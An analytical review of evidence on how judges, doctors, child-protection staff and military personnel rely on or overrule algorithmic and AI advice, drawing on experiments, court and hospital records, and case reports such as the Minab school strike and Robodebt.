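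Suppose an AI system flags 100 scans on which a radiologist sees nothing wrong, and five of them really show a bleed. Suppose also that an unnecessary second scan does one unit of harm to patients and a missed bleed does nine. If she dismisses every flag, she misses five bleeds, which is 45 units of harm. If she orders a second scan every time, 95 of them are unnecessary, which is 95 units. She should therefore dismiss the flags unless she can tell which five scans show a bleed.

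Her own interests, however, favour ordering the scans. Each of the five missed bleeds could lead to a lawsuit in which the plaintiff's lawyer shows the jury the ignored flag. The 95 unnecessary scans take up patients' time and money and cause them worry, but few people sue over a scan that found nothing. A radiologist who thinks only of her legal risk will therefore order all 100, although this does more than twice as much harm. Lawyers and doctors call this defensive medicine. It existed long before AI, but the AI adds a dated record of every warning that a doctor decided to ignore.

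In this situation, the safest course for the radiologist is to act whenever either she or the system finds something, rather than simply to follow the system. If she suspects a bleed and the system finds nothing, the negative result will not clearly protect her, so she should still order the scan. This incentive catches some errors of omission, because she still has to look for herself when the system flags nothing. But it also lets the system's false alarms through almost unchecked, which defeats one of the purposes of having a radiologist review them.

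### Expecting to justify a decision

The incentive matters only if people anticipate it. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) provides some evidence that they do. Participants estimated the value of a house, saw an estimate from either an estate agent or an algorithm, and revised their own. Some were deciding whether to sell the house. Others were stating its value on a business loan application, so they could expect someone to question the figure.

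When people knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy, those who had to report the value gave the algorithm more weight than those deciding whether to sell. In a follow-up experiment, people aiming to be objective preferred the algorithm more strongly than people aiming to be accurate. This suggests that an algorithm appeals to people who expect scrutiny partly because its figure looks impartial. Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted the first result, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

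Scrutiny didn't always favour the algorithm. People relied more on the estate agent when they learned that the agent had a high but imperfect accuracy rate, whether or not they had to report the value. The same information about the algorithm increased reliance less when people had to report the value. They may have worried that an outsider would hold a known error rate against them. Doctors might therefore be less inclined to use an AI system as cover if their hospital publishes its error rate, and the judges and social workers whose records later studies have examined may respond similarly.

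### Feelings, expectations and verdicts

Felt responsibility, expected blame and actual blame can differ for the same decision. The Belgian cadets felt less responsible when an AI advised them, whereas Leib and colleagues found that evaluators held selfish people more responsible for following an AI than for following a person. A reviewer may feel that the system made the decision while others hold the reviewer responsible. A radiologist may feel wholly responsible for her patient and think the AI's flag is wrong, but order the scan anyway because she expects a jury to blame her for ignoring it.

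A manager who sees both the reviewer and the radiologist accept the system's output might remind both of their responsibility. That might help the reviewer, but it would give the radiologist another reason to be defensive. She needs some assurance that a careful, documented disagreement with the AI will not count against her. It is hard to say which of the two cases is more common, because none of these experiments measured all three of how responsible people felt, how much blame they expected and how much they received for the same decision.

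The sums and consequences were also tiny or imaginary. A selfish student in Jena gained €2, the cadets risked simulated friendly troops shown as grey squares on a screen, and the participants who lied about dice cost the researchers very little. People may treat an excuse more casually when little depends on it. Or they may need one more when somebody could die, and then the experiments would understate how attractive moral cover is.

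The mock jurors read short descriptions and answered alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides, argue with each other and see the doctor in person, and many malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which facts make jurors more or less likely to find against a doctor than of how often doctors would lose. A doctor deciding what to do about a flag won't know the percentages, and is more likely to remember what the hospital's lawyer said in training or what happened to a colleague.

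## Records of courts, child protection and hospitals that use AI advice

A court or hospital that uses AI advice usually keeps a record of what the system recommended and what its staff then decided. These decisions had real consequences, and no researcher planted the errors. But a decision can match a recommendation that didn't influence it. For example, a long criminal record raises a defendant's risk score and also worries the judge, so a judge who never looks at the scores may still detain most defendants with high ones.

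Researchers therefore look for similar cases that received different advice. Some compare cases just above and just below the score at which the recommendation changes. Others compare decisions before and after a new policy, or study cases in which a fault displayed the wrong scores. The most reliable method is to choose at random which scores the decision-maker sees, but the court or agency must agree to cooperate.

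Most of the detailed evidence comes from American criminal courts, where the tools barely qualify as AI. In their research review *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that most risk scores rest on older statistical methods, which add up points for factors such as age and earlier convictions. They found only one system in use that relied on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. None of these scores comes with fluent reasons like those a language model gives.

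### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Suppose a court scores defendants from 1 to 20 and recommends release for those who score 10 or less. Judges release 80 per cent of defendants who score 1, and the rate falls by two percentage points with each extra point on the score, to 62 per cent at 10. It drops to 48 per cent at 11, then falls at the same pace as before to 30 per cent at 20.

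On average, judges release 71 per cent of defendants with a recommendation and 39 per cent of those without one. Most of this gap of 32 percentage points is because the second group looks more dangerous. If the release rate had kept falling steadily, it would have been 60 per cent at a score of 11. It was 48 per cent, so the estimated effect of the recommendation is 12 percentage points.

Judges could be reacting partly to a label if the court also calls everyone who scores above 10 "high risk". Suppose the court used the same label before it introduced recommendations, and the release rate already dropped by an extra 5 percentage points at the threshold. The recommendation then accounts for only the other 7. This estimate applies to defendants near the threshold and may not hold for someone who scores 2. It would be wrong if officials could take a point off the score of a defendant they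 wanted to help.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this method to study bail in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. After an arrest, an official gave the defendant between 0 and 24 points, mostly for criminal history, and telephoned a judge. The official could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but did not mention the points. Within a few minutes, the judge decided whether the defendant had to put up money to leave jail.

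In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The law did not change how the score was calculated. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving the official a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases. Before the law, judges released 31 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law raised that share by about 15 percentage points relative to the trend among high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. On these figures, judges still demanded money from more than half of the low- and moderate-risk defendants, despite the recommendation to release them without it.

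The threshold comparison gave a smaller effect. After the law, defendants who scored just below 14 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above. Before the law, the gap was 6.5 percentage points, because of the "high risk" label and because defendants just above the line more often had earlier felony convictions. The estimated effect is the difference between the two gaps, 6.2 percentage points. That is an increase of about 40 per cent, because only 16 per cent of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail.

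The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may not have heard before. To estimate how often judges had already heard it, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing that line made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points afterwards, which suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 per cent, the effect of the recommendation itself is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

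### Whether a recommendation protects the judge

If judges already knew the risk level, they learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation. Albright suggests that it protected them from some of the consequences of a mistake. The public can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out if a detained defendant would have caused no trouble. A judge who followed the law's recommendation can say that the legislature shares the blame for a bad release.

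In a simplified version of Albright's model, a judge releases a defendant without money bail when

*p* × *c* < *k*

where *p* is the chance that the defendant misbehaves, *c* is the damage to the judge's reputation if that happens, and *k* is the expected cost to the judge of being harsh. If *c* is 10 and *k* is 2, the judge releases people with a risk below 20 per cent. If the recommendation reduces *c* to 6, the limit rises to 33 per cent, although the judge's opinion of each defendant is the same as before.

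The best evidence that the labels did more than give judges information comes from people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could see without a label that these people were low-risk, yet their chance of avoiding money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

This does not establish that judges wanted protection from blame. They may have felt they ought to do what the legislature asked, or preferred not to have to give a reason. The court data contain nothing about blame, and Albright claims only that the results are "consistent with" reduced liability. The laboratory findings on moral cover make protection a plausible motive, but they cannot show what Kentucky's judges were thinking.

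*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards. Fear of blame would explain this, but a judge who wants to look tough before an election might detain more high-risk defendants even without an algorithm.

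### Risk scores in Virginia's sentencing

Virginia's courts began using two risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s. One recommended alternatives to prison or jail for nonviolent offenders with low scores, and the other allowed longer sentences for sex offenders with high scores. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that nonviolent offenders who scored just low enough for a lenient recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who scored just above the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

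Judges gave an alternative sentence to fewer than half of the people for whom the score recommended one. The score had no overall effect on how many nonviolent offenders went to prison or jail, because judges became harsher towards people with high scores. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time, whereas one would expect them to use it more if they were growing complacent.

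The score achieved so little partly because judges were lenient towards young offenders. Youth is among the best predictors of reoffending, so it raises the score, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had fully followed the score, young offenders' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders, but it actually rose by 4. A researcher who evaluated these decisions only by reoffending would count many of them as errors, although the judges may have predicted the risk correctly and also cared about something else. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem.

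In the version of their study published in an economics journal, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but led to longer sentences for young people.

Judges also used their discretion to be lenient more often towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. Racial disparities did not detectably widen across the state as a whole, but they did in the courts where the score had the most influence. The difference in leniency looks like selective adherence, though judges may also have known things about the defendants that are not in the records.

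Officials designed the sex-offender score so that it could only justify longer sentences, but sentences for sex offenders fell on average after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score acted as a "political shield" for judges who wanted to be lenient. Many judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have. The interviews are more direct evidence than Kentucky's records that judges want to avoid those consequences, but they don't show that this motive caused the fall in sentences.

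Estimates of how much the scores mattered in the two states seem to disagree, partly because they cover different outcomes and groups of people. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Doleac reported that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. Albright's larger effect is on money bail, and it may not fully show up in incarceration rates because some defendants pay and go home. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions in which a lenient recommendation raised the chance of avoiding incarceration by 16 per cent for drug crimes, 11 per cent for fraud and 6 per cent for larceny. Those figures describe only people rated low-risk, so they are compatible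 with no change overall.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe their randomised trial of a risk score in a working criminal court, which they believe was the first of its kind. In Dane County, Wisconsin, staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score, for every arrested person but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The printout recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. The judge always had a police officer's account of the arrest.

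The early data cover 1,891 cases, and seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. A later analysis of the same trial by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, includes the number of cases for each combination of recommendation and decision. From these one can calculate how often the judge demanded cash:

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
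|---|---|---|
| Recommendation was cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Recommendation was a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

The judge's decisions moved towards the recommendations in both kinds of case, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases after seeing it and in 69.9 per cent without seeing it. The first figure alone could overstate how much the judge relied on the score, because seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

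It is harder to find out whether the decisions improved. The judge can err by accepting a signature bond from someone who then misses court, or by demanding cash from someone who would have returned without it. The second mistake can't be observed, because nobody knows whether that person would have returned on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Ben-Michael and colleagues solved it with the random assignment. Let *q* be the share of defendants who would miss court if given a signature bond. It should be about the same in both groups, because only the case number separates them. Counting everything as a share of all cases in the group,

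mistakes = (bond, missed court) + (1 − *q*) − (bond, came to court)

The last two terms give the people who would have come to court but had to pay cash. Nobody knows *q*, but it disappears when one group's mistakes are subtracted from the other's. Among the 948 cases in which the judge saw the score, 221 defendants with a signature bond missed court and 484 did not. Among the 943 other cases, the numbers were 218 and 487. The difference is:

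(221 − 484) / 948 − (218 − 487) / 943 = 0.008

The judge's error rate was therefore 0.8 percentage points higher after seeing the score, which is close to no change. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement. But with this many cases, the margin of error is roughly 7 points in either direction, so the trial does not rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

In this court, the judge was generally right to overrule the recommendation. Following it every time would have led to significantly more mistakes about missed court dates and new violent crimes than the judge made, mainly because the score recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well.

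*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes bail judges who overrode 12 per cent of an algorithm's recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain. Ninety per cent of these judges did worse than the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges who did better were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, while the others were more likely to jail people from out of state, although being from out of state hardly predicts misconduct. Overruling an algorithm can therefore be either good judgement or algorithm aversion, depending on the court.

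### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is the closest these records come to an experiment with planted errors. Staff on the county's child-protection hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. It also flags the highest-risk families, and staff then need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

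For a time, the software misread some records as zeros, so some of the displayed scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff did on 11,802 calls before and after the tool was introduced. Most of the errors were small.

Staff investigated 66 per cent of the calls that the tool flagged, but only 57 per cent of those that it flagged by mistake. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Caseworkers offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the first group and 15 per cent of those they visited in the second. Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

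This shows that staff used other information, but not that they noticed the errors. Staff who never looked at the score would have produced the same pattern, because the families with scores that were too low had more worrying histories. A better test is whether the displayed score affected decisions about families who should all have been flagged. Staff investigated these families about equally often however low the displayed score was, which suggests that the fault caused few omission errors.

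That result is hard to reconcile with the rise in the share of such families that staff investigated, from 58 per cent before the tool arrived to 71 per cent afterwards. If the tool caused the rise, as De-Arteaga and colleagues believe, one would expect a smaller rise among families whose score was far too low. Perhaps there were too few of these families for the difference to show, or using the tool made staff more alert to certain kinds of history.

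Commission errors are harder to count. Staff investigated more than half of the families flagged by mistake, but many of them probably had correct scores just below the limit and might have been investigated anyway.

The staff had advantages that many users of AI lack. They heard the call themselves, could open the underlying records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. They also point out that the tool gave no reasons for its scores. With reasons, staff might have noticed the fault, or they might have decided they didn't need to look at the records.

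Officials in Maryland made arithmetical mistakes in applying sentencing guidelines, and Bushway, Owens and Piehl found in 2012 that the mistaken recommendations affected judges' sentences. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were too low for violent offences, but to discount those that were too high. Simple, official-looking advice can evidently mislead experienced professionals, at least when it errs in one direction.

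### Acceptance and override rates in hospitals

Hospital software can log whether a doctor accepted or dismissed each alert, but few studies report the results. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (2026) reviewed 50 studies, only 12 of which tested a system in live use. Four gave override rates, which ranged from 12 to 38 per cent. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2026) reviewed randomised trials of both AI and simpler rule-based systems. In the five studies that measured it, clinicians followed the advice 17 to 74 per cent of the time.

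A larger set of logs comes from MedGuard, a machine-learning system that checks whether a patient's prescriptions fit the recorded diagnoses. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) reports that MedGuard examined 438,596 prescriptions and raised an alert on 2.28 per cent of them, or about 10,000. Doctors accepted 56.55 per cent of its recommendations, compared with 43 per cent of the alerts from MedAware, another machine-learning system. In studies of older rule-based alerts, doctors overrode between 46 and 96 per cent.

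"Accepting" a MedGuard alert could mean changing the prescription or adding a missing diagnosis to the record. A doctor who added a diagnosis may already have been treating the right disease and only completed the record. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the changes doctors would have made without the alert.

Even a high acceptance rate would not by itself show automation bias. Suppose two hospitals each receive 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and doctors in both accept 900. In the first hospital, the 100 rejections include all 50 wrong recommendations. In the second, doctors reject 100 at random and catch only about five of the wrong ones. Both hospitals log a 90 per cent acceptance rate, but doctors accept about 45 wrong recommendations in the second and none in the first.

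Unlike the logs, a test on stored images of the ear shows whether clinicians were right to defer to AI advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians first disagreed with an AI system in 499 assessments and then accepted its answer in 79 per cent of them. Of the diagnoses they accepted, 96 per cent were correct. When they rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was correct only 32 per cent of the time. Across all 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's answer and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the correct first diagnosis, so at most 13 came from following a wrong answer from the AI.

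Acceptance also depends on the person, so a hospital's average could change simply because different radiologists are working. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026), a small trial of a drafting tool, one radiologist accepted 41 per cent of the suggestions and another accepted 68 per cent.

### Why staff seem less deferential than experimental participants

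Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence from courts does not suggest over-reliance. This fits the average influence of the advice, which is modest in most of these studies. But most court studies combine right and wrong advice, while experiments with planted errors measure what people do when the advice is wrong. Even if a judge changes only six decisions in 100 because of the advice, all six changes could be mistakes.

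Laboratory and field results also differ less than they first appear to. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people saw real algorithmic advice about defendants and changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases. Experiments with planted errors may produce more deference partly because researchers give participants reasons to trust the adviser and little other information. Judges and hotline staff have files, conversations and years of practice, as well as aims that no score includes, such as mercy towards the young.

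People may find it easier to overrule a score alone than a page of confident reasons, so the court and hotline records are weak evidence of how judges or social workers would respond to a language model.

Records are also poor evidence of motives. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new risk score for sentencing. In a table of decisions, a judge who never opens the score looks the same as one who studies it and disagrees. Interviews can distinguish the two, although judges may not want to admit that they followed a score to protect themselves.

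Some consultations are not recorded. Kentucky's data do not show what the official and the judge discussed on the telephone, so Albright had to estimate how often judges had heard the risk level. The problem is worse with chatbots, because a doctor can describe a case to one on a personal phone and then enter the diagnosis as her own. A study of the hospital's logs would count her as working without AI.

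The records often lack the correct answer too. Court records count arrests, but many crimes never lead to one. In Allegheny County, the evidence that staff investigated the right families comes partly from caseworkers' later decisions to offer services, and caseworkers can also misjudge a family. When staff decide not to investigate, no caseworker visits to find out whether they were wrong.

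## Case reports from war, government and business

Court and hospital records can show how often staff agreed with a recommendation, but they seldom show what each person in a decision chain knew. An inquiry into a single failure, if it has access to messages and witnesses, can sometimes establish who had seen which file, how long they had to read it, and what they assumed a colleague had already checked.

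Such investigations can't show how often chains fail, because nobody investigates reports that turned out to be sound. They also can't show directly what would have happened without AI. AI's involvement in a disaster doesn't mean that automation bias caused it. If the system's data were wrong and its users had no reason to know, the cause is bad data. If a superior left no time for checks, time pressure may explain more than trust does. If the rules required a cruel result, the policy is at fault.

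### A false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the American military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran.

The chain began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, which retells CNN's account, a Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and answered that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials.

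The officials treated the report as ordinary intelligence and prepared to intercept the ship. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* says that four of CNN's sources described the move towards an interception, and two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, with military aircraft already in the air. Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off.

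The analyst could have checked the chatbot's answer against the manifest, but CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so it is unclear whether this would have exposed the mistake. If the manifest plainly listed pumps for a desalination plant, the analyst ignored available evidence, which is automation bias. If it listed a part number that only an engineer would recognise, the analyst's main fault was sending out a guess as if it were a finding.

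The officials who received the report made a different mistake by trusting an analyst and a familiar format. They apparently learned only at the last moment that AI had helped to write the report, so they can't have given it extra weight for coming from a machine. Readers of a standard intelligence report expect that somebody has weighed the sources, but the format looks the same when a chatbot has filled it in. If the report had stated that a chatbot identified the cargo, the officials might have taken the closer look before any aircraft took off.

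Some of the causes lay outside the chain. Officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for verifying AI output, and some said that the technology was putting analysts under pressure to work faster. Several sources also thought that younger analysts trusted AI tools too readily, though this is only their impression.

CNN's account relies entirely on unnamed sources. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war", and the second remark is a guess about how China would have responded. Other outlets repeated CNN's story without independently confirming it. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and the coverage does not mention the military holding anyone responsible.

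American intelligence made a similar mistake in 1993, when the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. Errors of this kind can happen without AI, though one of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster."

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the same war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of how this happened is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. In it, unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry describe small failures that accumulated.

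| Step in the chain | What could have revealed the school |
|---|---|
| The main intelligence database listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Satellite images showed new walls and entrances by 2017, and painted walls and a football pitch in 2018 |
| An analyst noticed the changes and logged them in 2019 | The note was in a system with no connection to the main database, so later staff would have had to know where to look |
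| The site went into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets and became a recommended target for the first day | The age of the evidence behind the listing |
| The site passed through the military's usual stages of review before launch | A recent image, or the fact that the school operated openly |
| Civilian-harm specialists did not review the site | A map of nearby civilian buildings, which such reviews normally include |

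Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data to help staff choose and coordinate targets. It is unclear whether Maven nominated the school. The officials said that the site "ultimately emerged" as a recommended target after staff entered it into Maven, which could mean that the software ranked it highly or that people chose it with the software's help. In either case, the site was already on a list of candidates, so Maven did not discover it. Military Times reports that officials had also not said whether a human verified the target at all.

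The officials did say that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too much on Maven's AI. These staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. If they took the absence of a warning to mean that the intelligence was sound, they made an omission error, much like the British screening readers who missed cancers that their system had not marked. The readers' system was designed to find cancers, however, whereas Palantir's spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. A person familiar with the matter said that Palantir added tools for this only after the strike. The staff may therefore have relied on a safeguard that didn't exist, and the officials could not explain why the staff expected one.

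Bad data would have endangered the school even without AI. In 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had the wrong location for its intended target and military databases still showed the embassy at an old address. In Minab, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the investigators' two central findings were the missed note and the unconnected systems.

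The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that planners used images about seven years old, which did not show the school. Images from about 2019 should have shown it, since its walls and pitch were visible in 2018. Either the planners' images were older than that, or someone looked at images of a school and did not recognise it, which would be a failure of checking as well as of data.

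The administration chose to rush because it wanted an overwhelming first strike, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Maven cut the time needed to work on target lists from hours to several minutes. If a proper look at recent imagery takes an hour per target, 25 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one working week, which is a small effort for an organisation as large as the Pentagon. But Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, leaving one of the ten people at Central Command, and planners did not involve that group. Nobody can be sure that its review would have caught the mistake.

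In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. This is less of a contradiction than it looks, because some people failed to update the database and others relied on software to detect the error. Still, each group of sources may have reasons to prefer its version, because officials responsible for the database benefit if the public blames Maven, and Maven's supporters benefit if the public blames the database.

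The only public official findings come from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which reported in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. The mission considered this worse than negligence and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. The findings are also about a state, not named individuals.

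The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon's own report has been nearly complete for months, but in October 2026 officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force the report's release. Until it is released, the evidence that staff relied too much on AI comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

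### Lavender in Gaza

The parties disagree about what Lavender, an Israeli military software system, is. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. They described a machine-learning system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. According to the officers, the army approved its use after a sample suggested that it was right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, before authorising an attack.

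The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

On the officers' figures, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. Checking that the target was a man would catch only the errors that involved women. A reviewer with 20 seconds can find little contrary evidence, so automation bias may not fully explain the quick approvals. If this account is right, commanders made the more important decision when they accepted a known error rate and a cursory check. The officers also said that commanders permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, a policy that improving Lavender's accuracy would not change.

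Both accounts could be partly true, because written rules may require an independent examination that reviewers under pressure don't carry out. Records of how long each reviewer spent and which files they opened might show whether reviewers carry it out, but the army has not published any. No public inquiry has assigned responsibility for a strike that relied on Lavender.

### The USS Vincennes

A crew can also kill civilians by disbelieving a machine. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays their height, speed and identification signals.

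The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. A crew member linked it with a military identification code, and others began to call it an F-14 fighter. Crew members then reported that it was descending towards the ship, but Aegis had recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian code. About seven minutes after take-off, Captain Will Rogers ordered the crew to fire two missiles.

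Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's investigation, compared the crew's statements with the system's recordings and concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He attributed the false reports partly to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people fitted the information to the attack they expected. Intelligence had warned of Iranian attacks around the Fourth of July holiday, and the gunboats made one seem more likely. The cadets in the West Point experiment also classified aircraft under time pressure, but they were not under fire.

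The officers could have checked the aircraft's height on a console, but the large displays did not show height, and someone had to compare successive readings to see that the aircraft was rising. Later analysts suggested that a change of track numbers could also have caused confusion. The system had given the airliner a new number and reassigned its old one to an American aircraft that was descending far away, so anyone who entered the old number could have read a correct height for the wrong plane. If that happened, the crew did not simply reject good output, and the design of the system contributed to the mistake.

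The recordings make this the best documented of the military cases, although they show what Aegis received, not what each person saw or heard. The investigators also belonged to the organisation they were investigating. The Navy did not punish Rogers. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

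Public inquiries into benefit systems have had months to question officials and obtain their documents. In the Netherlands, a parliamentary committee heard witnesses under oath and published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. The Dutch Data Protection Authority separately investigated how the tax office used nationality data.

The Dutch tax office used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model used Dutch citizenship as an indicator, which the Data Protection Authority found unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that officials did not learn why the model had given a family a high score. They could check the family's documents, but not whether the family had been flagged for a sound reason.

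The worst harm came after the selection. Officials often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small shortfall or a missing document. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove a payment of €300 might have to return all of it. These demands came from a strict reading of the law, not from the model, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. A fraud team also treated entire groups of parents as suspects because they had used the same childcare agency. Replacing the model with a fair lottery would have spread the investigations more evenly, but many innocent families would still have gone into debt.

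The committee criticised ministers, the tax office, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and stayed in office. The case is an unusually well-documented example of the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

### Robodebt in Australia

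Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used a simple formula rather than AI. It took a person's yearly income from the tax office, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits.

Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. The formula averaged her earnings to $1,000 a fortnight across the whole year, so she appeared to have hidden $13,000 during the 13 fortnights she was out of work. If she couldn't produce old payslips to prove otherwise, the government demanded money she didn't owe.

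Before Robodebt, staff treated mismatches in tax data as a reason to investigate, and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt removed most of that work and left claimants to disprove the debts. Automation bias among reviewers can't explain many of the false debts, because no reviewer examined the calculation before those letters went out.

Senior officials had evidence against the scheme. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging was probably unlawful without new legislation. The proposal to the cabinet left out this warning. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, decided that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so his reasoning never reached a court that could have stopped the scheme, and the letters continued until 2019. The officials were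 at fault for protecting a policy that promised savings, which they could have done without any particular trust in computers.

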